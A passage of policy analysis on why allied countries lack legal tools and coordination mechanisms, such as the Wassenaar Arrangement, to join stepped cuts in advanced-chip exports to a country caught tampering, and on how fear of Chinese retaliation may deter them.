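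Neither country has an obvious tool for a 25% cut aimed at one buyer country. According to CSIS, US allies generally have no China-wide controls on advanced chips, with the partial exception of Taiwan. The EU has no equivalent of the American blacklist and has to sanction particular companies instead. Allies might therefore need new laws before they could follow each step of the ladder.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be too slow to coordinate such cuts. Adding an item to its lists needs the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. A one-year penalty would be over by then. Its founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state.

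Allies may also fear retaliation. In 2022, as the Netherlands moved closer to American export policy, China's ambassador there warned that "China won't just swallow this". A smaller country caught tampering would have less power to retaliate, so allies might apply the stepped cuts to it but hesitate to apply them to China. Suppliers could make this hesitation harder to exploit by committing to the steps in advance, before any of them has a particular country to protect.
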